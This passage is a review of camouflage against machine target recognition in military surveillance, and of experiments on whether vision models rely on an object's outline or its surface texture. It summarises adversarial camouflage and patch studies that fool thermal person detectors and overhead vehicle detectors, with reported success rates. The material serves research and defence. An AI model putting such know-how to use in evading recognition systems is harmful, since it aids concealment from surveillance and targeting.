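# Camouflage against machine target recognition, and how far recognition models depend on an object's outline

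## How a recogniser finds a target and what camouflage tries to change

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects of military interest in sensor data and classifies them, for example as trucks, tanks or cargo aircraft. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (Chern, Groener and colleagues, 2020) traces ATR to the search for enemy bombers in radar data during the Second World War. It now covers photographs, thermal images and radar images from aircraft and satellites. Camouflage is much older, and for most of its history it had to deceive only human observers.

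Early recognition software followed rules that engineers wrote. Most newer systems use neural networks, which learn from labelled images. Their designers do not choose which features of a vehicle the network uses, so it is hard to predict whether a different paint pattern or outline would defeat it. In 2021 a developer of automatic target recognition (ATR) software, who also wanted protection against an adversary's ATR software, asked the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center, a US defence research service, about this. Piner and Motes (2021) compiled the reply from open sources in *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield*.

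### From image to decision

Suppose a satellite photographs a cargo truck eight metres long and two and a half metres wide. The sensor limits how much detail reaches the recognition software. Chern and colleagues work with satellite images in which each pixel covers 0.3 metres of ground, fine enough to show objects as small as cars. At that resolution the truck is about 27 pixels long and 8 wide, and painted detail much finer than a pixel averages away before the software receives the image. In the 10-metre images of the Sentinel-2 satellites, the whole truck would fit inside one pixel. A thermal camera records heat and a radar records echoes, so paint that transforms the photograph may have little effect on a thermal or radar image.

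The software then has two jobs. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (Sami, Nasrabadi and Rao, 2023) separates them into detection, which locates a vehicle, and classification, which identifies it. Some systems divide the work further. Lincoln Laboratory proposed a radar design in 1993 that *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) treats as the classical one. In it, a fast pre-screening step discards obvious background, a second step separates real targets from natural clutter, and only what is left reaches the classifier, so a truck discarded at the first step is never labelled.

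In current research, a "classifier" is a model that gives one label to a whole image or image crop. A "detector" locates objects in a larger image and gives each a box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For the truck, a detector might output a box around it, the label "truck" and a score of 0.85.

Somebody also has to choose a confidence threshold, below which the software discards a box. GATR, the Lockheed Martin system that Chern and colleagues describe, has a default threshold that balances missed objects against false detections, which the user can change. The remaining boxes go to a database and then to human analysts. Other systems rely less on people. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Bhanu, Dudgeon and colleagues, 1997) defines automatic target recognition to include both "autonomous" and "aided" recognition, and mentions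 missiles that use it to find a target again in flight. If a missile has no link to a human, no analyst can check a doubtful box.

A surveillance system that misses the truck in one image may still detect it in the next frame or with another sensor. For this reason, the review *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attacks against the whole surveillance pipeline rather than one isolated model. Most published experiments still test an isolated model.

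### Hand-built matching and learned detectors

*Automatic Target Recognition*, Bhanu's 1986 survey, describes systems in which the software separated a candidate object from its background and computed a list of features that the designer had picked. Most of these features were geometric. Hu's moments were a popular choice because they summarise a region's shape in numbers that stay the same when the region moves, turns or changes size. A simple rule then compared the object's features with those of known targets. After classification, the system prioritised the targets, tracked them and chose an aimpoint, which might be inside the target's silhouette.

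Some later systems matched contours directly. The 1997 editorial describes one by Der and Chellappa that took a target's silhouette from a 3D computer model and tested for brightness differences along that outline in the image. Olson and Huttenlocher matched the direction of edges as well as their position, and found that adding direction reduced false alarms. The approach was still in use in 2013, when Murphy, Rodriguez and Peterson fitted a 3D vehicle model to satellite photographs and radar images to recover the vehicle's position and pose (*Detection and Recognition of 3-D Targets*).

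Software like this relies on the outline by design, so a changed contour will spoil the match. Recognisers of Bhanu's day also had high false alarm rates, which he attributed partly to clutter with the same shape as the targets. From directly above, for example, our truck's silhouette is a plain rectangle, much like a shipping container or the roof of a shed.

To build a learned detector, analysts draw boxes around the objects in a collection of images, and training adjusts the network until its own boxes agree with theirs. Chern and colleagues trained aircraft detectors on 719 images of passenger and cargo aircraft, plus 362 military aeroplanes from 20 satellite images. The better-documented of their two models found 92% of the aircraft, and 96% of its detections were correct. These figures are good, but they don't show which features the network used. Wing shape, surface markings or the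 concrete underneath could each have contributed, because training favours anything that separates aircraft from non-aircraft in those particular images. Finding out how far a learned model depends on outline therefore requires experiments.

### The cues a truck offers

The silhouette is the region inside the truck's outer contour, with no interior detail. Global shape is broader and includes the overall arrangement of parts and contour, such as a short cab, a gap and a long cargo bed. Local shape means edges, corners and small parts, regardless of their arrangement. A model that relied on local shape might classify a windscreen edge, a wheel and a square corner as a truck even if they were in the wrong places.

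Texture is repeated or fine-grained surface pattern, such as the ribs of a canvas cover or blotches of paint. In computer graphics the word means the image wrapped round a 3D model, and papers that simulate vehicles use it that way. Colour and shadow are separate cues. The background may also help, since trucks tend to stand on tracks and roads and a detector could learn to associate those settings with trucks.

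A US Army and Marine Corps camouflage manual, *ATTP 3-34.39/MCRP 3-17.6A* (2010), lists colour, shape, shadow, texture and pattern among its "recognition factors". According to the manual, colour matters less at longer range because distant tones merge, and in a desert a target's shadow can be more conspicuous than the target. The manual also warns about the dark area beneath a vehicle and the tracks leading up to it. This advice concerns human observers and the sensors of the time, and a neural network might weigh the same cues differently. Ordinary photographs contain many of these cues at once, so a high accuracy score does not show which ones the network used.

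### What each kind of camouflage changes

Blending, which biologists call background matching, lowers the contrast between the truck and the gravel and grass around it. If it works, the recogniser does not detect the truck. But a pattern that suits one background may not suit the next, so the manual does not prescribe a single paint pattern. Even a perfect match with the ground does not remove the truck's shadow.

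*Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* repeats Stevens and Merilaita's standard definition of disruptive camouflage as markings that create false edges and boundaries and so hinder recognition of the true outline. *Disruptive Colouration and Perceptual Grouping* explains that an outline is a strong cue to an object's presence and identity, so bold contrasts at the body's edge may hinder recognition most. On the truck, a dark patch that runs off the side of the cargo bed can merge with dark grass and make the rest look like two unrelated pale shapes.

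Paint of this kind changes the truck's surface but not its contour. Nets over part of the vehicle, or the projecting panels that the manual calls camouflage sails, do change the contour. The manual groups paint and panels together under "disrupting", but they are separate treatments for the question of whether recognition models depend on outline.

Dazzle camouflage is meant to distort an object's apparent speed or range. *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception* traces the idea that this distortion may help the object escape even after an enemy has seen and identified it. Navies painted warships this way in the First World War. A detector working on one still image doesn't estimate speed, so it has no speed estimate for dazzle to distort. Dazzle could still affect tracking software, and a striped hull might confuse a detector for other reasons.

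Disguise and decoys leave something in plain view. *Finding a signal hidden among noise*, a paper on animal camouflage, distinguishes avoiding detection from being detected but misidentified, which corresponds closely to the two jobs of ATR software, detecting objects and identifying them. The software may still draw a box around a truck disguised as a shed but give it the wrong label. A decoy truck is meant to make the software draw a box where there is no truck, causing a false alarm and possibly leading the other side to waste a missile.

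Most of what researchers know about these methods comes from studies of people and animals. The manual cites US field tests, completed in 1995, in which human aircrews attacked targets with and without camouflage. Hiding, blending, disguising, disrupting and decoying each raised the targets' chance of survival to some degree. *Efficiency Analysis of Disruptive Color in Military Camouflage Patterns* says that knowledge of disruptive colour comes mainly from studies of animal bodies.

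### Unfamiliar patterns and computed patterns

Neural networks made possible a kind of camouflage with no counterpart in nature. It uses adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A surface pattern designed this way for an object is called adversarial camouflage, and one that covers only part of the object or scene is called an adversarial patch. A program typically computes the pattern by making many small changes and keeping those that lower the model's score. The resulting pattern need not resemble the background or break up the object's outline to a human eye.

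A model can also fail on a pattern that was not computed to fool it. If every truck in the training images was green or sand-coloured, a truck in pink and white checks is out of distribution (unlike the training data), and its score may drop for that reason alone. A fair test of computed camouflage therefore needs a random pattern in similar materials and colours as a control.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran such a control in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*. They fixed squares of insulating aerogel, which appear black to a thermal camera, inside clothing and used an optimisation program to choose the layout. Against YOLOv9, a widely used detector, the optimised clothing had a success rate of 80.11% indoors and 76.85% outdoors, compared with 26.53% and 23.03% for randomly placed squares. Most of the effect therefore came from optimising the layout,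 but the squares interfered with detection even when placed at random.

*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) compared camouflage patterns for vehicles seen from above, built from coarse blocks in five fixed colours. In the simulator used to design the patterns, a random one succeeded 3.16% of the time and an optimised one 12.70%, even though the optimised one left parts such as the windows bare. In a second, more realistic renderer, the figures were 20.24% and 44.64%. The optimised pattern did better in both, but the random pattern's success rate rose more than sixfold when the rendering software changed, which is a reason not to reuse a control figure from one experiment in another.

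The two kinds of failure also support different conclusions about which cues the model uses. If random paint hides a truck whose outline has not changed, the model was evidently relying partly on the surface. A computed pattern is weaker evidence of this, because the program may have found an obscure flaw that does not affect how the model recognises ordinary trucks. More varied training images should help with paint that is merely unfamiliar, but they will probably help less with computed patterns, because an opponent can compute a new one against the retrained model.

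### Thresholds and metrics

If new paint lowers the truck's score from 0.85 to 0.45, its box disappears when the threshold is 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 brings the box back without any change to the model.

The drawback is easier to see in a larger scene, with invented numbers. The detector gives each of ten trucks a score of 0.85. It also wrongly labels a shed as a truck, with a score of 0.60, and does the same with three shipping containers, which score 0.48 each. Painting four of the trucks then lowers their scores to 0.45 each. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real trucks found.

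| Situation | Trucks found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before painting, threshold 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | n/a |
| After painting, threshold 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 100% |
| After painting, threshold 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0% |

Chern and colleagues report a search of 119,000 square kilometres of Pennsylvania. Over an area that size, even three extra false alarms per square kilometre would add up to 357,000.

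Attack success rate, in the last column, is the share of objects recognised before a change that the model misses or mislabels after it. The same paint can score 100% or 0% depending only on where the detection threshold is set. Average precision avoids this by using the whole ranking of detections. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is plotted by varying the threshold. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) uses its mean form, mAP, as the main measure. A simple way to compute average precision is to go down the list of detections from the highest score and average the precision at each real truck. This gives 1.00 before painting and 0.87 after, a modest drop given that the paint hid every truck it covered at the usual threshold.

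A third option is to report the fall in the score, here 47%. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) uses this measure. For real flights, it compares scores with and without the patch as a ratio, because perfectly matched pairs of images are hard to obtain from the air. However, a large fall may still leave the score above the threshold.

Papers also define success differently. A detection normally counts only if its box overlaps the true box enough, measured as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) counts an attack as successful when no "person" box exceeds an overlap of 0.5. *UV-Attack* (2025) argues that this customary value overstates the effect of attacks. For example, if the truck's 27-by-8-pixel box shifts three pixels parallel to its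 short side, the overlap falls to 0.45 and the attack counts as successful, though an analyst would still find the truck. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues correct for chance changes in detection. They take the number of vehicles the detector found before the change but missed after it, subtract the number it missed before but found after, and divide by the number it found originally.

### Kinds of evidence

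Laboratory tests on image classifiers come closest to showing which cues a model uses, because they can set one cue against another or remove cues one at a time. However, they mostly involve everyday objects rather than military vehicles. In simulation, a researcher can change only a vehicle's paint or only its outline and capture images of it from every side. This shows what could work, if the rendering is faithful. Pasting patterns into real photographs tests models on real scenery but leaves out the effects of printing, lighting and the camera.

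Tests with printed and painted objects restore those steps. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) illustrates how much results can depend on them, comparing one attack on a cup applied as pixels, as a printed sticker, and as a patch generated in the physical scene. Battlefield reports can show what soldiers do to their vehicles and sometimes what happened to those vehicles, but usually without a control group. Hardening experiments test whether a model trained to resist one pattern, or to rely more on shape, also resists the next pattern.

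## Experiments that set an object's shape against its texture

To test whether a network relies on an object's outline or its surface appearance, researchers create images that combine one object's outline with another's surface appearance, or they remove surface detail entirely. Most of these tests use classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The early classifiers tested were all convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters and combine the results over many layers.

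### Silhouettes, outlines and borrowed surfaces

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19. In most of their tests an image counted as recognised if the right name was among the network's five most probable answers. People recognised the silhouettes, outlines and figurines easily. VGG-19, the better of the two networks, did not:

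| Test images | VGG-19 gave the shape's name |
|---|---|
| Silhouettes with another object's surface | 8 of 40 |
| Glass figurines | 2 of 20 |
| Outline drawings | 2 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes on white | 20 of 40 |
| Red silhouettes on white | 9 of 40 |
| White silhouettes on black | 7 of 40 |
| Silhouettes with their parts rearranged | 5 of 6 |
| Silhouettes with a sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 |

VGG-19 named the texture in only 7 of the 40 images in the first row, and in most of them it named neither the texture nor the shape. It labelled an aeroplane covered in otter fur "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". It gave the texture a higher probability than the shape in 23 images and a lower one in 17. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, sums up these results by saying that the networks relied on texture, which is a stronger claim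 than the counts support.

Animals account for most of that difference. Shape outweighed texture for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. Trucks and aircraft are manufactured objects, so the overall totals probably overstate how far changing only their surface would push such a network towards texture. Even so, the correct name was among the network's top five answers for only 7 of the 20 manufactured objects.

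Of these experiments, the silhouette test comes closest to repainting an object. The contours were the same in all three colours, yet VGG-19 recognised 20 black shapes, 9 red ones and 7 white ones. It recognised a cannon in black but not in red, when its answers included "fire engine". The outline drawings gave it even less information, and "envelope" was its first or second answer for 14 of the 40, probably because they were white with thin black lines.

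Baker and colleagues then tested what kind of shape the network was using. They took six silhouettes that VGG-19 could recognise, including a warplane, a hammer and a violin, and rearranged the parts. VGG-19 still recognised five of them, while people who saw each one for a second got 23% right. When they instead kept the arrangement and cut small teeth into the edge, VGG-19 recognised none and people got 92% right. They concluded that these networks use local shape but have no access to global shape.

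Six images are weak evidence for "no access". Rearranging the parts also had some effect, since the correct name was, on average, 2.26 times as probable before the rearrangement as after it. The teeth may have acted partly as a misleading texture, because VGG-19 often gave curly-haired dogs as its answer. Still, the pattern is the reverse of the human one, and it suggests that a ragged edge could impair recognition by a network of this generation more than a rearranged outline would.

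### Cat shapes in elephant skin

A network trained on photographs could fail to recognise a bare silhouette simply because silhouettes are unlike its training images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) encountered this problem when comparing people with four convolutional networks: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Both people and networks recognised almost all the original colour photographs and did equally well in greyscale. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on edge drawings. The researchers therefore used style transfer to test shape against texture in images closer to real photographs.

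Style transfer uses a trained network to measure an image's content and style. Content is how strongly the network's filters respond at each position, which preserves the picture's layout. Style is which filters tend to respond together across the whole image, regardless of position, which captures textures such as wrinkles or fur. A program takes the content of a cat photograph and the style of a close-up of elephant skin, then adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until it roughly matches both. The result is a cat with grey, wrinkled skin. For this image, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three labels.

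Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories that included aeroplanes, cars and trucks. They used only source images that all four networks had classified correctly. Their analysis excluded the 80 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people took the main test. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The researchers grouped the networks' ImageNet categories into the same 16, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

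Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%.

In a control experiment closer to the case of a painted truck, Geirhos and colleagues cut a texture to fit inside a sharp silhouette instead of blending two images, much as Baker and colleagues had done. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images. The researchers found the images harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less cleanly. But paint leaves a vehicle's contour sharp, so the 22% figure for ResNet-50 on the blended images probably overstates the effect of paint.

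To test whether the network was unable to learn shape or just had no need to, the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface detail no longer indicated the category. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used for the test images, to avoid rewarding familiarity with a single method. After further training on these pictures, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

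The stylised pictures were much harder to classify from small details. A network that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right name among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of the stylised ones. The result on ordinary photographs helps explain the original preference for texture, since a network can get most of ImageNet right by this measure without ever seeing a whole outline.

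Geirhos and colleagues also used their networks in the object detector Faster R-CNN and tested it on everyday photographs. Its mean average precision was 70.7% with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 70.6% with the version trained on stylised pictures, so the large rise in shape bias did not improve detection by itself. Training on both stylised and ordinary pictures raised the score to 74.0%, and a final round of training on ordinary ones raised it to 75.1%. They also reported greater robustness to many image distortions.

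### What the ratio leaves out

The percentages for people and networks come from one formula:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 cue-conflict images. It labels 150 by their shape, 550 by their texture and 300 as something else. Its shape bias is 150 / (150 + 550), or 21%, since the calculation leaves out the 300 other answers.

A network with 15 shape answers, 55 texture answers and 930 others would also have a shape bias of 21%, although it recognises almost nothing. Shape bias can also rise without the network using shape any better. If the first network's texture answers fell from 550 to 150 and it gave other answers instead, its shape bias would rise to 50%, even though it still gave 150 shape answers.

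For camouflage, the 300 answers that matched neither cue matter as much as the 550 that matched the texture, because both are misidentifications. If the network had recognised all 1,000 objects with their normal surfaces, the new surfaces would have an attack success rate of 85%. Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match one of the two cues, so it doesn't measure the share of painted vehicles that a model would still recognise.

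### Where the preference for texture comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported shape and texture answers separately. Their ordinary ResNet-50 classified 11.7% of the images by shape and 48.4% by texture. About 40% of its answers matched neither, and its shape bias was 19.5%.

"The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks" first tested whether these networks find shape harder to learn than texture. AlexNet and ResNet-50 were trained on images whose shape and texture belonged to different classes, with either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. The fairest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, so that the two cues differed only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. This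 suggests that the preference for texture comes mainly from training on ImageNet rather than from the design of the networks.

One cause was that training programs usually show the network a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, enlarged to full size. Such a piece may contain plenty of fur and very little of the animal's outline. When Hermann and colleagues used the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

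Altering the appearance of the training images had a larger effect. With colour distortion, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training, the shape bias reached 62.2%. This reflected greater use of shape, since shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of all images while the share matching neither cue hardly changed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 71.1%.

Other changes mattered less. SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, gave a shape bias of 37.0%. Ordinary training with labels and the same alterations gave 40.4%, so SimCLR's shape bias probably came mostly from the alterations. Replacing convolution with attention, which weighs nearby parts of an image by their content and position, gave 20.2%, against 23.2% for a matching convolutional network.

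Hermann and colleagues also looked for shape information inside networks that mostly classified images by texture. They froze ResNet-50 and trained a simple classifier on the output of its last convolutional layers. The classifier identified shape correctly 66.2% of the time and texture 80.9%, where chance was 6.25%. Much of the shape information was therefore still present near the end of the network, and some of it was lost in the final steps. This weakens Baker and colleagues' claim that shape plays only a small part, although the classifier may have been relying on local edges rather than the overall arrangement.

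These results mean that in automatic target recognition, the training images matter at least as much as the type of network. Random cropping, one of the causes of texture bias that Hermann and colleagues found, may have a much weaker effect with satellite images, because a crop will usually contain all of a truck 27 pixels long or none of it. ResNet-50's score on images of cats and clocks is a poor estimate of how much a detector trained on satellite images relies on shape.

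### Transformers and vision-language models

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to relate distant patches to one another. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, review earlier studies that found them more shape-biased than convolutional networks. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, is more shape-biased still, and one large version scores about 60%. According to the same review, only classifiers built from image-generating models had reached human levels of shape bias. Since attention alone made little difference in Hermann and colleagues' test, larger training sets and captions may explain part of the increase.

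Gavrikov and colleagues then measured shape bias in vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model. They showed each model Geirhos and colleagues' images and asked which of 16 listed objects best described each one. In a second test, they asked for a short description. Shape bias ranged from 47.9% to 73.8% on the multiple-choice question. For models that could do both tasks, it averaged 61.6% on the question and 63.9% on the descriptions.

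The published figures also let us recover the answers that the ratio discards. The ResNet-50 rows below come from Hermann and colleagues, and the others follow from Gavrikov and colleagues' results on the multiple-choice question.

| Model | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-50, altered training images | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% |
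| GPT-4V | 33.4% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 47.9% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 53.3% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 73.8% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 61.0% | 28.3% | 10.7% | 68.3% |

InstructBLIP has the highest shape bias, but InternVL names the shape more often. GPT-4V's count is low partly because it refused to answer about 10% of the time. Even InternVL, the strongest model in the table, failed to name the shape in 39% of the images, so a conflicting surface could still mislead it.

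Models with larger language components were sometimes more shape-biased and sometimes less. Despite its 37 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), Emu2-Chat had a shape bias of only 52.9%.

Instructions had a limited effect too. Gavrikov and colleagues used a program to search for prompts that pushed InternVL towards shape or texture, and its shape bias varied between 49% and 72%. The search used the test images themselves, so an operator should not expect so wide a range. Prompts that asked for the shape often gave much the same result as neutral ones, which suggests that telling such a model to disregard a vehicle's paint would have little effect. Instructions also had a limited effect on people. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape and name the texture, the participants' shape bias fell only to about 70%.

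These vision-language models date from 2023 and early 2024, and their developers have since released several newer generations. The scores, like the earlier ones for ResNet-50 and CLIP, can't establish how current models would do.

Researchers still use the test on smaller, specialised networks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training of an image network. *The Shape of Events* (2026) finds a similar shift in a network trained with the help of data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures. The paper describes this only as a change of preference, because Burgert and colleagues have shown that the test alone does not measure reliance on a cue.

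### Doubts about the cue-conflict test

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that the images, the ratio and the list of permitted answers all distort the results. They first argue that style transfer does not separate shape from texture cleanly. They compared how well networks recognised each category by "shape" in the cue-conflict images with how well the networks recognised it in silhouettes and edge drawings. The "shape" scores correlated with scores on the edge drawings but had little relation to scores on the silhouettes. The "texture" scores were also related to scores on the pure shape images, which suggests that the textures still contained some shape information.

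Bottles have no distinctive surface texture, so Geirhos and colleagues used a photograph of many bottles side by side as the "bottle texture". That photograph is full of small bottle outlines, so it also contains information about shape.

The lack of a clear link between shape bias and dependence on silhouettes matters more for camouflage. Nets or panels can change a truck's outer contour while leaving the edges of its windscreen and wheels visible. If a model relies mainly on inner edges like these when it classifies objects by shape, it could have a high shape bias and still depend very little on the silhouette.

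Style transfer also does not control how strongly each cue appears. In one image an elephant texture makes a keyboard's shape unrecognisable, and in another a clock texture hides a bear. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the cues, and participants often disagreed about the texture. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

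The third problem is the restricted list of answers. If a network's first choice is "tank" and its second is "truck", a test that offers "truck" but not "tank" will count the second choice as a correct answer. Averaged over a set of convolutional networks, shape accuracy was 4% and texture accuracy 21% with all the ImageNet labels available. With the short list, they rose to 20% and 30%. For the same networks and images, the shape-bias formula applied to these averages gives 16% with all the labels and 40% with the short list.

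Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each test image isolates one cue as far as the researchers could manage. Human agreement rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

The new score is based on where the correct label ranks among all the network's answers. First place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The average over all the images is the network's sensitivity to the cue being tested, either shape or texture. If the correct label ranked first, second and fourth on three shape images, shape sensitivity would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. The researchers also report both sensitivities, so a network that uses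 both cues poorly can no longer be mistaken for one that uses both well.

Several comparisons change on the new test, REFINED-BIAS. ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.77 on the old test but 0.49, almost evenly balanced, on the new one. On the old test, adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny computed changes to an image, raised shape preference more than methods designed to teach shape. On the new test it had no significant effect on preference and did not increase sensitivity to either cue. Swin, a transformer that builds up from local regions to the whole image, looked less shape-biased than a plain vision transformer on the old test, but it is more sensitive to shape on the new one. Three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart to CLIP, showed no consistent shape preference on the old test, but all three preferred shape on the new one.

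The two tests also give opposite results for compressed networks. Engineers often store a network's numbers less precisely so that it can run on small hardware, a step called quantisation. As Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to 2, the old test showed a growing preference for shape, even though the networks were becoming less accurate. On the new test, sensitivity to both shape and texture fell, and so did the preference for shape.

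The corrections to the ratio and the list of answers are persuasive, since both faults are visible in the arithmetic. The case for the new images is less certain. Kim and colleagues judged them partly by whether training methods that ought to encourage reliance on shape raised the shape score, which assumes that those methods work as intended. Their definition of shape includes local structure as well as the silhouette, so a high score does not show that a network depends on the outline. REFINED-BIAS also presents shape and texture separately, so it does not test what happens when they conflict, as when a truck's outline is intact but its paint is unlike anything in the training images.

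## Experiments that remove one visual cue at a time

When two cues conflict, a network may follow one of them even though it can recognise objects without it. Suppose a classifier can recognise objects from either their outline or their surface alone, but gives the surface slightly more weight. It will always label a truck's outline filled with elephant skin "elephant", so its shape bias on such images is 0%. If a crew sprays a real truck plain grey, leaving no useful surface pattern, the same classifier will still recognise the truck by its outline.

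Plain camouflage paint removes a surface cue, so its effect depends on how much the model relies on the surface. A pattern that resembles something else also adds a false cue, so its effect also depends on how much weight the model gives that cue relative to the object's outline.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, set out to measure reliance. They weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and counted how many the networks still classified correctly. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network.)

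### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Their title contradicts that of Geirhos and colleagues, whose ResNet-50 chose shape over texture only 22% of the time. Like Kim and colleagues, they argue that the "textures" in the cue-conflict images also contained shape information, and add that style transfer copied colours too.

The texture also covered the background, so an image that combined an aeroplane's shape with a clock's texture had the clock pattern in the sky too. This matters because a convolutional network adds up local evidence from the whole picture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) erased the texture outside the object's silhouette, without changing the networks or the objects' shapes. The shape bias of ordinary networks rose about as much as it had with training on stylised pictures. This is the most important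 objection for camouflage, because paint covers the vehicle but not its background.

The human score may also be too high, because participants answered by clicking small silhouette icons, which could have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own experiment, but they showed no cue-conflict images, so the size of the icons' effect remains unknown.

They also object that a choice between shape and texture leaves out colour, and that style transfer suits only photographs of everyday objects. Weakening a cue works on any labelled images, including satellite images.

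### Shuffled, smoothed and grey photographs

Burgert and colleagues disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid leaves many parts of an object whole but puts them in the wrong places, which disrupts global shape. A six-by-six grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also cuts through the parts, which disrupts local shape as well. The researchers weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, so fine patterns fade while strong edges stay fairly sharp. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

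The test used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. The images appeared as briefly as in Geirhos and colleagues' test, but participants could also answer "not clear". The networks classified the same images, and an answer counted as correct only if the right category had a probability above 0.5.

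The results are relative accuracies, meaning accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. A network that recognises 95 of 100 original photographs and 76 of the 100 altered versions keeps 80% of its accuracy.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
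| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Swin | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 performed about equally well on images with smoothed surfaces and images with rearranged parts, but lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy when the shuffling cut through the parts. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind rely mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict experiment may have made this look like a bias towards texture. Baker and colleagues' results with silhouettes fit that account, since VGG-19 still recognised most silhouettes with rearranged parts but none with a sawtooth edge.

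A modern training recipe raised the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept under local shuffling from 28% to 62%, close to the vision transformer's 64%. CLIP came closest to people overall. But some newer designs did no better than ResNet-50 with the older training. EfficientNet kept 24%, and MobileNetV3, the smallest network tested, kept 22%. Network size matters if the recogniser has to run on a small drone, but it cannot fully explain these low scores, because EfficientNet is larger than either ResNet-50.

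Some of the improvement may also come from training on images that resemble the test images. The modern recipe for training ResNet-50 includes pasting pieces of one photograph into another and erasing random rectangles, so the network has already been trained on pictures with hard-edged blocks in the wrong places. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities could affect their results.

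### How much each alteration removes

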